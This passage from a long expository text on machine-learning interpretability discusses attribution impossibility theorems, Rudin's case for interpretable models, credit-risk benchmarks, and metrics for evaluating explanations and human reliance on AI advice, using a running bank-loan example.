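- The feature can vary within some range around the input, and the baseline includes values outside the range the user cares about.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with bends outside it. Neural networks meet this condition and linear models do not.
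- The user has no other information about the model, and the guarantee has to hold for every model in the set.

The last condition is the most open to dispute, because a bank trains its model on real data rather than choosing one to defeat SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at average performance. For a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, the sign of a complete and linear attribution gave the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time.

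They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval, and tested whether attributions showed which direction to move a feature and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. LIME and gradients, which the theorem doesn't cover, did much better on some of the tabular datasets but no better than chance on images.

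These findings undermine some published uses of SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. They recommend defining the question exactly, then querying the model directly. They calculate that, for ten features and a model whose output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs of the model would detect sensitivity more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. The bank needs only one run to learn whether a particular applicant would be approved with debts at 20%.

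Some later methods drop one or both of the properties. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) keeps linearity but rejects completeness as too restrictive, and *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for language models, has neither. The theorem doesn't apply to these methods, but they may still fail to answer the user's question. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit, that linear attributions fail even for some very simple functions when features are correlated. It proposes attributing the output to groups of features.

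Correlation also makes rankings unstable. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider rankings of features by their importance to a whole model. They proved that when features are interchangeable enough for equally good models to rank them in opposite orders, no ranking can match each model, survive retraining and put every feature in order. In their example, a credit model's top feature switches between income and the debt-to-income ratio when a lender retrains it on the same data with a different random seed. They found such instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging over at least 25 trained models and reporting ties, but the average may not describe the one model that refused the applicant. (They also summarise Bilodeau's theorem as proving that completeness and linearity can't coexist, which is wrong, since SHAP has both.)

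The broadest follow-up is by Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if it lets a user rule out some pattern of outputs on other cases that the prediction alone would allow. By this standard, a user learns nothing from gradients when the model could be any differentiable function, or from SHAP values when it could be a decision tree of any depth. Collecting any finite number of explanations doesn't change this. Both kinds of explanation become informative if the user knows that the model is simple enough, such as a tree of limited depth. The standard is demanding because it counts only what a user can exclude with certainty. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful hints for finding bugs.

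Counterfactuals do better if the search guarantees that no closer change would flip the decision, but practical searches rarely offer that guarantee. Without it, approval at debts of 35% doesn't even establish approval at 34%. The bank can check by running its model at every whole percentage from 0 to 35. If the model approves all of them, the bank can tell the applicant that any of those debt levels would have been low enough, provided nothing else in the application changed.

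## Choosing between an interpretable model and a post-hoc explanation

A bank that has to run its model 36 times to support one sentence in a letter may wonder whether it needs an opaque model at all. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known argument that it does not. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, reasons roughly as follows:

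1. A post-hoc explanation must differ from the opaque model somewhere. If it matched the model everywhere, it would itself be an interpretable model, and nobody would need the opaque one.
2. An explanation that is wrong or leaves too much out can mislead people, which is dangerous in decisions about matters such as parole or medical treatment.
3. An interpretable model that is just as accurate often exists.

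For high-stakes decisions, Rudin concludes, people should use the interpretable model.

### Whether an explanation has to be wrong

Rudin is discussing post-hoc explanations that use a simpler model to imitate the opaque one. If the two agree on 90% of cases, the simpler model misrepresents the opaque one in the other 10%. A bank could find those cases by running both models on every application. The explanation is harder to check when the models agree, because they can give the same output for different reasons.

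Rudin argues that this happened when ProPublica journalists built a linear model to imitate COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Their model used race, and they concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after they had accounted for age and criminal history. But race is correlated with both age and criminal history, and COMPAS doesn't seem to be linear. The imitation may have used race to reproduce a pattern that COMPAS got from something else.

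Some post-hoc explanations, though, don't imitate the whole model. The counterfactual "With debts at 20% of income, we would have approved your loan" is a single claim, which the bank can confirm by running the model once. The claim is correct, though incomplete. Rudin objects that the bank can't tell which change an applicant would find easiest, such as paying off debts or finding a better-paid job. This is a fair complaint about a letter that suggests only one change. A scorecard lets applicants see all the options and choose.

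### COMPAS and the chest X-rays

Someone has to enter more than 130 facts to calculate a COMPAS score. If 1% of entries contain a typing error, and the errors are independent, about 73% of scores are based on at least one mistake. In slides for a talk, Rudin (2021) gives the example of Glenn Rodriguez, who was denied parole because of a miscalculated score. The score also doesn't account for how serious the current offence is, and a judge who doesn't know this may assume that it does.

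Rudin compares COMPAS with a rule list found by CORELS, a program that searches for the best short list:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

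On data from Broward County, Florida, the list's rates of false alarms and missed arrests were similar to those of COMPAS. This is a strong argument against buying a secret score when a free one performs as well. It is weaker evidence about complex models, because COMPAS may not be complex. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks people could understand it if its owner published the formula. However, Rudin cites other studies in which interpretable and standard machine learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

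In the medical example, John Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They noticed that it was using the word "portable", which appeared on some images to indicate the type of X-ray machine. A network like this can become much less accurate in a hospital with different equipment. Rudin says that an interpretable model would have exposed the fault, but so would a post-hoc explanation. LIME exposed the same kind of fault in the newsgroup classifier that relied on message headers. The X-ray case therefore supports inspecting models by either method. Rudin's argument for interpretable models is stronger when somebody has to justify a decision about one person, because a plausible but wrong reason can then do direct harm.

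### The Rashomon set

Rudin bases her claim that accurate interpretable models often exist partly on experience. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest that asked entrants to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted an additive model, which was as accurate as the black boxes and won a prize. In an earlier project on New York City's power grid, the algorithms her team tried differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data, and fixing these errors improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

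There is also a theoretical argument. The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all the models whose loss is within a margin θ of the best:

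*R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }*

*F* is the family of models being considered, *L* is the loss (the average error on the training data) and *f̂* is the model with the lowest loss. If the best model misclassifies 14% of the bank's past loans and the bank sets θ at one percentage point, the set contains every model that misclassifies at most 15%, including the three-item scorecard.

Intuitively, a large set of good models can include many kinds of model, so some of them are likely to be simple. Semenova and colleagues first make this precise by treating the simple models as a random sample of the complex ones. If there are 100,000 complex models and 1% of them are good, a sample of 526 gives a 99% chance that the best simple model performs nearly as well as the best complex one. If only 0.1% are good, the sample needs to be 5,156. They admit that this is artificial, since nobody picks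 simple models at random.

They then replace random sampling with two conditions. Every good complex model must have a simple model close to it, and a small change in a model's predictions must make only a small difference to its loss. In the loan case, suppose every good complex model has a simple neighbour that decides at most 0.5% of past loans differently. A complex model that misjudges 14.2% of loans then has a simple neighbour that misjudges at most 14.7%, which is within the margin. If the set contains 50 complex models so far apart that no two can share a simple neighbour, it also contains at least 50 simple models.

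The size of the set matters less to this proof than the intuition suggests. The best complex model, which is wrong in 14% of cases, has a simple model close to it that is wrong in at most 14.5%. An accurate simple model therefore exists even if the set is small, and a larger set only guarantees a wider choice. The conclusion depends mainly on the condition that every good complex model has a simple one close to it, which is much of what a sceptic would dispute.

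### When the argument fails

That condition fails if none of the simple models resembles the good ones. For example, a sum of separate curves can't closely match a model in which missed payments count only when debts are high. The condition on loss can also fail if the bank measures closeness by scores instead of decisions, because a tiny change in the scores may move many applicants across the cut-off.

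Even when both conditions hold, the simple model may be no use to a loan officer. "Simple" here means that the model comes from a smaller mathematical family, whose members could still be too complicated to follow. Finding the model can also take a very long computation. And the bank cares about future applicants, whose data it doesn't have. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify for real methods and datasets.

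They therefore looked for indirect evidence in 38 datasets. For each one, they sampled 250,000 decision trees per round of testing to estimate what share of all such trees was nearly as good as the best model. They also ran five standard algorithms, from logistic regression to boosted trees. Where the share was largest, all five algorithms performed within about five percentage points of one another. This led to a rule of thumb, repeated in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), that if several very different algorithms perform similarly, a simple model is probably worth looking for. The bank could run this comparison in an afternoon. But a five-point gap could mean misjudging 20% of loans instead of 15%, which would matter a great deal to a lender.

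Noise also affects how many good models there are. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, calls a problem noisy if identical inputs can have different outcomes. Two loan applicants with the same record may differ in whether they repay, whereas a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. Complicated models tend to fit accidents in noisy training data and do worse on new cases, which pushes designers towards simpler models, many of which perform about equally well. Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate vision and language, but says they haven't made noticeable progress on many noisy problems "because they can't".

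### Accuracy on tables of data

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested that claim by comparing 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. The strongest conventional method was CatBoost, which builds boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. The newer methods were tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on huge numbers of mostly artificial tables. They take a bank's past loans and a new application as input and make a prediction without further training.

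Baesens and colleagues measured accuracy with AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen customer who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best foundation model, TabPFN-3, averaged 0.764, and CatBoost averaged 0.750. In further experiments, they varied the number of loans and the share of defaults, and included logistic regression, a linear model that banks have long used for scorecards.

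| Data | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 loans (average of nine datasets) | 0.700 | 0.677 | 0.673 |
| 15% of loans default (six large datasets) | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.716 |
| 0.25% of loans default (the same six) | 0.718 | 0.683 | 0.689 |

Lending is a noisy problem, and a complex network performed best on it, so it is too strong to say that complex models can't beat simpler ones on noisy problems. Its gain over CatBoost is small, though, with an estimated 43% probability that the two are practically equivalent, meaning within 0.01 of each other. The gap between TabPFN-3 and logistic regression is larger, and too big for a bank to ignore. With a 15% default rate, TabPFN-3 ranks about 78 of every 100 pairs correctly, and logistic regression about 72.

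But logistic regression is a weak representative of interpretable models because it can only model linear effects. Rudin makes this point in the 2025 essay and also counts sparse additive models and optimised decision trees as simple. Baesens and colleagues didn't test an additive model, so their results don't settle how much accuracy a bank would lose by using one. Their results also show the risk of ranking models by AUC alone. TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults in all 14 datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average, while logistic regression was almost exactly right on average. A bank that approves loans above a fixed score would have to correct for this.

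Other comparisons are more favorable to additive models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes additive models as competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but less accurate when the outcome depends on combinations of many features. It also notes that boosted trees generally beat neural networks on tabular data. Tabular foundation models have changed that ranking. *A Closer Look at TabPFN v2* (2025) tested an earlier version of TabPFN against 26 methods on 261 datasets. TabPFN came first on 25% of the datasets, compared with 9% for CatBoost.

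Billa and colleagues compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting a number, additive models built from boosted trees and a method that searches for short formulas usually did best. For choosing between two categories, such as "will repay" and "will default", no method was consistently best, and the properties of a dataset didn't help predict which would do best. A bank therefore has to try several interpretable methods before concluding that they are all less accurate. Methods that search for very small models also took significantly longer to train.

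In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) try to get the accuracy of a foundation model from a linear rule. They fit one linear model to the foundation model's predictions for the whole dataset. For each new case, they use the foundation model to find similar past cases and fit a second linear model to the first model's errors on those cases. The prediction is the sum of the two models' outputs. This method trailed the foundation model TabICLv2 by 1.1 percentage points and beat CatBoost in 266 of 386 evaluations.

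A loan officer could check the final sum for any applicant, and every contribution in it would be exact. But the weights differ from one applicant to the next, and Eisenberg and colleagues note that the contributions don't show how the features affected the choice of similar cases. The sum could subtract different amounts for two applicants with equal debts, and it would be hard to say why. Like a concept bottleneck, the design has an opaque step followed by a readable one.

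### Images and text

Rudin's main example of an interpretable model for images is a prototype network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with typical heads, throats and feathers. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks that Rudin's colleagues built it from. Like those of other prototype networks for images, its measure of similarity is still opaque.

Nobody has built an interpretable model that can do everything a leading language model does. The most ambitious attempt so far is Steerling-8B, but most of its computation is still opaque. Rudin's advice to use an equally accurate interpretable model doesn't help when there isn't one, although an organisation can still decide not to use an opaque model for a particular decision.

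### The case for post-hoc explanation

Post-hoc explanation is easiest to defend in science, where researchers use it to find out how nature works. Suppose a network predicts a disease from the activity of thousands of genes, and an attribution method gives one gene a high value. A biologist can treat this as a hypothesis and test it in the laboratory. The explanation doesn't have to match the network everywhere to suggest a good experiment, and if it is wrong, the biologist has lost some time. An applicant refused by a bank can't test an explanation this way, so the bank would have to test it before sending it.

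Another defence compares models with human experts. An experienced loan officer may be good at spotting bad risks but unable to say how, and the reasons the officer gives afterwards may be no more faithful than a machine's post-hoc explanation. Employers accept the officer's judgement because of their track record, so it can seem unfair to demand more of a model.

The comparison with loan officers shows that people can reasonably rely on judgement they can't follow. But an officer, unlike a model, can listen to an applicant who missed two payments while in hospital. A model also applies the same mistake to everyone, whereas one officer's prejudice affects only that officer's customers. And a good track record doesn't remove a lender's legal duty to give reasons.

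Validating a model's performance is indispensable, as checking a track record is when relying on an expert, but it may not be enough without an explanation. Validation can miss faults that the test data share with the training data. If most of the test X-rays had come from the same hospital as the training X-rays, the network that relied on the word "portable" would have passed. Banks also can't fully validate their refusals, which are the decisions people most want explained, because they never find out whether refused customers would have repaid.

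### Positions taken in 2026

Interpretable modelling and post-hoc explanation can be used together, although Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus (2026) present them as contrasting paradigms in *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning*. For example, a bank could use SHAP on boosted trees to discover that debts and missed payments interact, then add a term for that pair to an additive model. Rudin also accepts using opaque models to find out how much accuracy is possible.

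Almost 50 researchers from universities and companies go further in a position paper. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, want to stop using post-hoc explanations to win users' trust in complex models. They repeat Rudin's argument that an imitation of a black box is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness, and propose four replacements:

- Verification, in which qualified experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify how well it performs.
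- An "AI epistemology", meaning firmer scientific foundations for claims about what these systems know.
- Systems adapted to particular groups of users, with experts to mediate between the system and the public.
- Model-centred interpretability, or technical analysis of how a model computes its outputs, without claims that this explains the world.

Afroogh and colleagues accept that post-hoc methods can help developers find bugs, and their criticism doesn't extend to interpretable models. They also draw on Robert Hoffman's review of 34 systems that generated explanations. In that review, explanations that adapt to the user through interaction improved people's understanding the most, but few systems offered them.

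Verification would be useful to the bank alongside explanations, but it would be a poor replacement for them. An applicant who sees a certificate that the model is right about 85% of past customers still can't tell whether the bank has recorded the missed payments correctly. The proposal also has the same weakness as Rudin's first premise, because a counterfactual that the bank has checked doesn't imitate the model.

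Rudin, Afroogh and colleagues, and defenders of post-hoc explanation in science can all agree that an untested explanation is a poor reason to trust a model, and that post-hoc methods help find faults. They differ mainly over what to do when no interpretable model is accurate enough. Rudin doubts that this happens often in high-stakes work, and in 2018 had not yet encountered a case. Afroogh and colleagues, who write mostly about deep networks and language models, assume that it does and would rely on verification. Defenders of post-hoc explanation would keep the explanations and test them.

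### A decision procedure, applied to the loan

A designer can settle most cases with four questions.

1. How much harm could a wrong or unexplained decision do, and does the law require reasons?
2. Do the data consist of named features that people understand, or of raw images, sound or text?
3. How much less accurate is the best interpretable model on the organisation's own data?
4. Who has to follow the model, and can they?

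A refused loan can do serious harm, and the law requires the bank to give reasons, so the bank should use an opaque model only if it can show a substantial benefit. Interpretable models have their best record on data like the bank's, a table of named features with noisy outcomes. If the bank also reads payslips from photographs, it will need a neural network to do so, but an employee or the applicant can check the income figure the network extracts before it enters the credit model.

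To answer the third question, the bank should set aside its most recent loans for testing and train several models of each type on the older ones, with equal care. The interpretable models should include scorecards, rule lists and additive models, and those needing post-hoc explanation should include boosted trees and a tabular foundation model. The bank should decide beforehand how large a gap in performance between the two types it would accept.

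Suppose the best additive model misclassifies 3,000 of 20,000 recent loans (15%) and the boosted trees misclassify 2,920 (14.6%). Only one of the models is right on 1,000 of these loans, the boosted trees on 540 and the additive model on 460. The standard error of the difference is about √1,000, or 32 loans, so the 95% confidence interval for the boosted trees' advantage of 80 loans runs from about 18 to 142. The boosted trees are probably better, but by less than one loan in a hundred.

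Before accepting even that loss, the bank should examine the 1,000 disagreements. If many involve applicants with both high debts and missed payments, adding a term for that combination may close most of the gap. The bank would then have to confirm the improvement on loans that it hadn't used to find the problem.

The bank can use the fourth question to choose between interpretable models. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that additive models of similar accuracy can have quite different curves. The bank can therefore give officers two or three such models and keep the one whose scores they predict best. A regulator can read the same curves to check for unlawful grounds, and the applicant's letter can state how much the debts and the missed payments each took off the score. The apartment experiment suggests that officers will still need a warning about unusual applications.

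With these figures, the bank should choose the additive model. If the gap were five percentage points and no repair reduced it, keeping the boosted trees could be reasonable, because the errors include refusing good customers. Rudin has proposed requiring organisations that use a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The bank should publish that comparison, and its letters should include only claims it has checked by running the model on the applicant's own record.

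## Choosing what to measure

A letter may confuse the applicant even if the bank has checked every claim in it, and a faithful explanation of a score may still lead a loan officer to approve a bad loan. The bank has to test its explanations to find out whether this happens, and it should decide beforehand what result would count as success.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort tests by who takes part and what they do.

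| Level | Example at the bank | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users, real task | Loan officers decide on applications with or without explanations | Whether the explanations improve these decisions | Whether they would help other people with other tasks |
| Lay people, simplified task | Members of the public predict the model's output for short, invented applications | Whether people can understand this kind of explanation | Whether a busy officer will use it well |
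| No people | A program counts the items on a scorecard, or deletes the top-ranked features and reruns the model | Whether the explanation is short or faithful | Whether anybody understands it |

Doshi-Velez and Kim want results at each level to inform tests at the others. Counting the items on a scorecard is a reasonable test once experiments have shown that people follow shorter cards better. Tests without people also suit immature methods and cases where an experiment would be unethical. For real tasks, they recommend comparing the software's explanations with ones written by a person, which is a demanding standard. The bank could compare its software's explanations with an experienced officer's notes on the same files.

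A simplified task can point to the wrong design, as Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. They used the task of judging whether a pictured meal contained more than a certain share of fat, with a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. The AI's explanations either showed similar meals or listed the ingredients it had supposedly recognised. In one experiment, 183 people only had to predict the AI's answer, and they trusted and preferred the similar meals. In another, people judged the fat content themselves with the AI's help, and they trusted and preferred the ingredient lists. The tasks also differed in another way, because the people who predicted the AI's answer already knew the true fat content. But the people who judged the fat content themselves caught more of the AI's errors when they saw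 similar meals, so a designer who followed their preferences would have picked the explanation that was worse at exposing errors.

### Ratings

A rating is usually the average answer, on a scale from 1 to 7, to a question such as "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" Ratings are easy to collect and can help identify which sentences confuse people. But they are poor evidence of understanding, because people tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work (the illusion of explanatory depth).

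Ratings of trust don't show what people will do, either. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed AI advice at the right times. They point out that someone may trust a system highly just because it tends to agree with them. Twenty of the experiments collected ratings as well as recording behaviour, which at least lets researchers compare the two.

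### Predicting the model's output

A test of simulatability measures how much better people predict the model when they have explanations:

*gain = share of outputs predicted correctly with explanations − share predicted correctly without them*

In a forward test, people predict the model's output for a new input. In a counterfactual test, they see an input and its output, then predict what the model will do with an edited version of that input. For example, a loan officer might see that an applicant scored 0.42 and predict whether the same applicant would score above 0.50 with no missed payments.

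Such tests are easy to get wrong. An explanation that includes the model's score gives the answer away. If the model approves 80% of applications, someone who always guesses "approved" will be right 80% of the time. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a test with four controls against such problems:

1. In the forward test, the examples with explanations were different from the inputs on which people made predictions.
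2. People made all their predictions once without explanations, which gave a baseline.
3. The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so that people couldn't succeed by working out the true answer.
4. People had to make a prediction for every input. Otherwise, a method whose explanations cover only a few easy cases would have had an advantage.

The 32 participants, all students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, gave 2,166 usable responses. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used a table of personal facts to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, predicted its outputs for new inputs, studied the same examples again with explanations, and repeated their predictions.

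Hase and Bansal compared five methods. LIME and prototypes work as described earlier. Anchor finds a rule that almost guarantees the output, such as the presence of a particular word. The decision boundary method shows a series of edits, the last of which flips the output, and the composite method combines the other four. The table gives the change in correct predictions, in percentage points. Its first two columns of results and its last two group the same responses in different ways.

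| Method | Film reviews | Personal facts | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Of these changes, only LIME's gain on personal facts and the prototypes' gain in counterfactual tests were statistically significant. Even these estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for LIME's gain, for example, runs from about 2 to 20 points. With 20 comparisons, chance alone would make about one look significant. The students also saw every example and every test input twice, so practice may account for part of any gain. A control group that reread the examples without explanations would have shown how much.

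An explanation can leave out what people need to predict a model's output when the input changes. In one case, the model had classified a review of a "bittersweet" film as positive, and Anchor gave that word as the reason. The edited review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed other words too, and the output became negative. Anchor's rule covered only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it was no help in predicting this change. Across all the methods, 7 of 13 responses to this item were correct.

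The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7. On personal facts, the composite explanations received the second-highest average rating, 5.1, although they raised correct predictions by only 0.3 points. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in correct predictions of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. A weak relationship is still possible, but a designer couldn't use these ratings to choose the most useful method.

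Even a well-run simulation test doesn't show whether people will notice a model's errors, because someone can predict the model's output well and still miss them, as in the apartment experiment.

### Accuracy and reliance

Suppose the bank gives its officers 100 old loans with known outcomes, chosen so that the model is right about 70 and wrong about 30. For each loan, an officer either accepts the model's answer or gives the opposite one. Some officers see explanations and others don't. The simplest measure of their decisions is accuracy:

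*accuracy = (right answers accepted + wrong answers rejected) / all cases*

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 70 | 56 | 63 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 30 | 15 | 21 |
| Wrong answers rejected, of 30 | 15 | 9 |
| Accuracy | 71% | 72% |
| H, the share of right answers accepted | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| F, the share of wrong answers accepted | 0.50 | 0.70 |
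| d′ | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| c | −0.42 | −0.90 |

The explanations made officers much more willing to accept the model's answers, whether right or wrong. The officers accepted seven more right answers and six more wrong ones, so their accuracy barely changed. A bank that measured only accuracy would conclude that the explanations had made almost no difference.

The result also depends on how often the model is right in the test, so two studies of the same behaviour could reach opposite conclusions. If officers' acceptance rates for right and wrong answers stayed the same but the model were right in half of the cases, the explanations would lower accuracy from 65% to 60%. If it were right in 85% of them, the explanations would raise accuracy from 75.5% to 81%.

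The overall rate of acceptance, which rises here from 71% to 84%, is no better on its own. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and people who follow it 66.7% of the time. Their accuracy could be anything from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which answers they follow. Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan used the rate of acceptance to measure trust in an experiment on fake hotel reviews. When *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed the experiment by how well people's decisions turned out, information about the model's accuracy helped more than heatmaps did.

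Researchers should therefore report H and F separately. F is the rate of overreliance, and 1 − H is the rate at which people reject good advice.

### Telling right advice from wrong

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, separates two reasons why H and F might change. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied it to people who oversee AI systems in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, and Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use it for accepting or rejecting advice:

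*d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)*

*c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]*

Z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve: Z(0.50) is 0, Z(0.80) is 0.84 and Z(0.90) is 1.28. The theory assumes that each piece of advice gives the officer an impression of how sound it is. Right advice tends to make a better impression than wrong advice, but the impressions overlap, forming two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the curves' centres is d′, which is higher when the officer is better at telling right advice from wrong. The officer accepts any advice that makes a better impression than a cut-off, whose position is c. The officer leans towards accepting advice when c is negative and towards rejecting it when c is positive.

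For the officers without explanations, d′ is 0.84 − 0 = 0.84 and c is −0.5 × (0.84 + 0) = −0.42. For those with explanations, d′ is 1.28 − 0.52 = 0.76 and c is −0.5 × (1.28 + 0.52) = −0.90. The explanations made the officers slightly worse at telling when the model was right and much more willing to accept its advice. If officers had become this willing to accept its advice but kept their original d′, they would have decided about 73 cases correctly. The bank might have got that result just by telling officers to follow the model more often.

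*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern in a real experiment. Explanations increased how often people responded correctly to advice, by 2.1 percentage points for one form of advice and 3.8 for another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on whether people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The gain is therefore not evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

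The formulas don't work when somebody accepts all the right advice or none of the wrong advice, because Z(1) and Z(0) are infinite. This happens often in short tests. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends adding 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the number of cases. An officer who accepts all 7 right answers then gets an H of 7.5/8 = 0.94.

A more negative c isn't necessarily a fault. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* treats overreliance as a cut-off that is too lenient for the stakes. If only the costs of errors matter, an officer should accept advice when the evidence for it, expressed as odds, exceeds

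*(share of advice that is wrong / share that is right) × (cost of accepting wrong advice / cost of rejecting right advice)*

With 30 wrong answers, 70 right ones and both kinds of error equally harmful, this is 0.43, so officers should accept the model's answer unless the evidence against it is stronger than about 2.3 to 1. By that standard, even a c of −0.90 is slightly too strict. If accepting wrong advice is five times as harmful as rejecting right advice, the figure rises to 2.1, so officers should accept the answer only when the evidence favours it by more than about two to one.

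*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) raises a related objection to scoring reliance case by case. It distinguishes "outcome-graded" reliance, which counts as appropriate if the advice turns out to be right, from "strategy-graded" reliance, which counts as appropriate if the AI could be expected to do better than the person. Suppose a new officer is right 60% of the time on some type of application and the model is right 90% of the time. An officer who follows the model on a case it gets wrong has overrelied by the outcome standard, but has made a sensible choice. H and F remain useful for comparing groups that saw the same cases, but they are an unfair way to grade one officer on one loan.

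### Asking for a first answer

Some of the 56 right answers that officers accepted without explanations were probably answers they would have given anyway. To separate agreement from influence, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ask people to decide once before they see the advice and again afterwards. They then calculate two rates:

*relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice*

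*relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice*

Both measures range from 0 to 1, with 1 ideal. Both leave out cases in which the person and the model agree from the start, so an explanation that exposed an error they both made would not raise either score.

Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures with 200 people, each of whom judged whether 16 hotel reviews were fake. The AI misjudged half of the reviews. Half of the people also saw highlights on the words that LIME identified as most important to the AI's judgment. With these highlights, RAIR rose from 29.6% to 38.9%, a borderline statistically significant difference. RSR fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, which could easily be due to chance.

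Without highlights, people in Schemmer and colleagues' study kept their first answer in 70% of the cases in which the AI rightly disagreed with them and 72% of those in which it wrongly disagreed. They mostly stuck to their own view whatever the advice, so the high RSR probably doesn't show that they could recognise wrong advice, as Schemmer and colleagues concluded. Treating the group averages as H and F gives a d′ of about 0.04 without highlights and 0.23 with them, so the highlights may have helped a little. People may also have become more compliant with highlights, since RSR fell slightly, though not significantly.

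The two rates can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included similar examples raised RAIR by 0.3% to 32.9% compared with feature-based ones, but lowered RSR by 1.0% to 24.6% compared with no explanation. The examples would have looked like a clear success if the paper had reported only RAIR.

Whether people seem too trusting or too stubborn depends on which cases the researcher counts. Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets, counting only cases where people and the AI disagreed. People adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. That gives a c of about +0.63, a strong lean towards rejecting advice. The officers in the invented table have a negative c partly because the table includes cases where they would have agreed with the model anyway. In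 the four datasets that also tested explanations, Berger and colleagues found no clear overall change in d′ or c.

Asking for a first answer may also change the behaviour that researchers want to measure, as it seems to have done in the apartment study. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used a procedure with more than one step, and 20 used novices. The bank's officers are not novices. If they normally see the score as soon as they open a file, the bank should also run a test in which they see it immediately.

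### How much an explanation could help

Suppose a careful test finds no improvement. The explanation may be bad, or there may have been nothing for it to improve. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, offer a way to tell these apart. A researcher first specifies a decision, the possible facts that matter to it, and a score for each combination of decision and fact. The researcher can then calculate three values:

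- The theoretical value is the most that anyone could gain by using the information in each case. It equals the average score of an ideal reasoner who knows each case's features, minus the score of one who has to treat every case alike.
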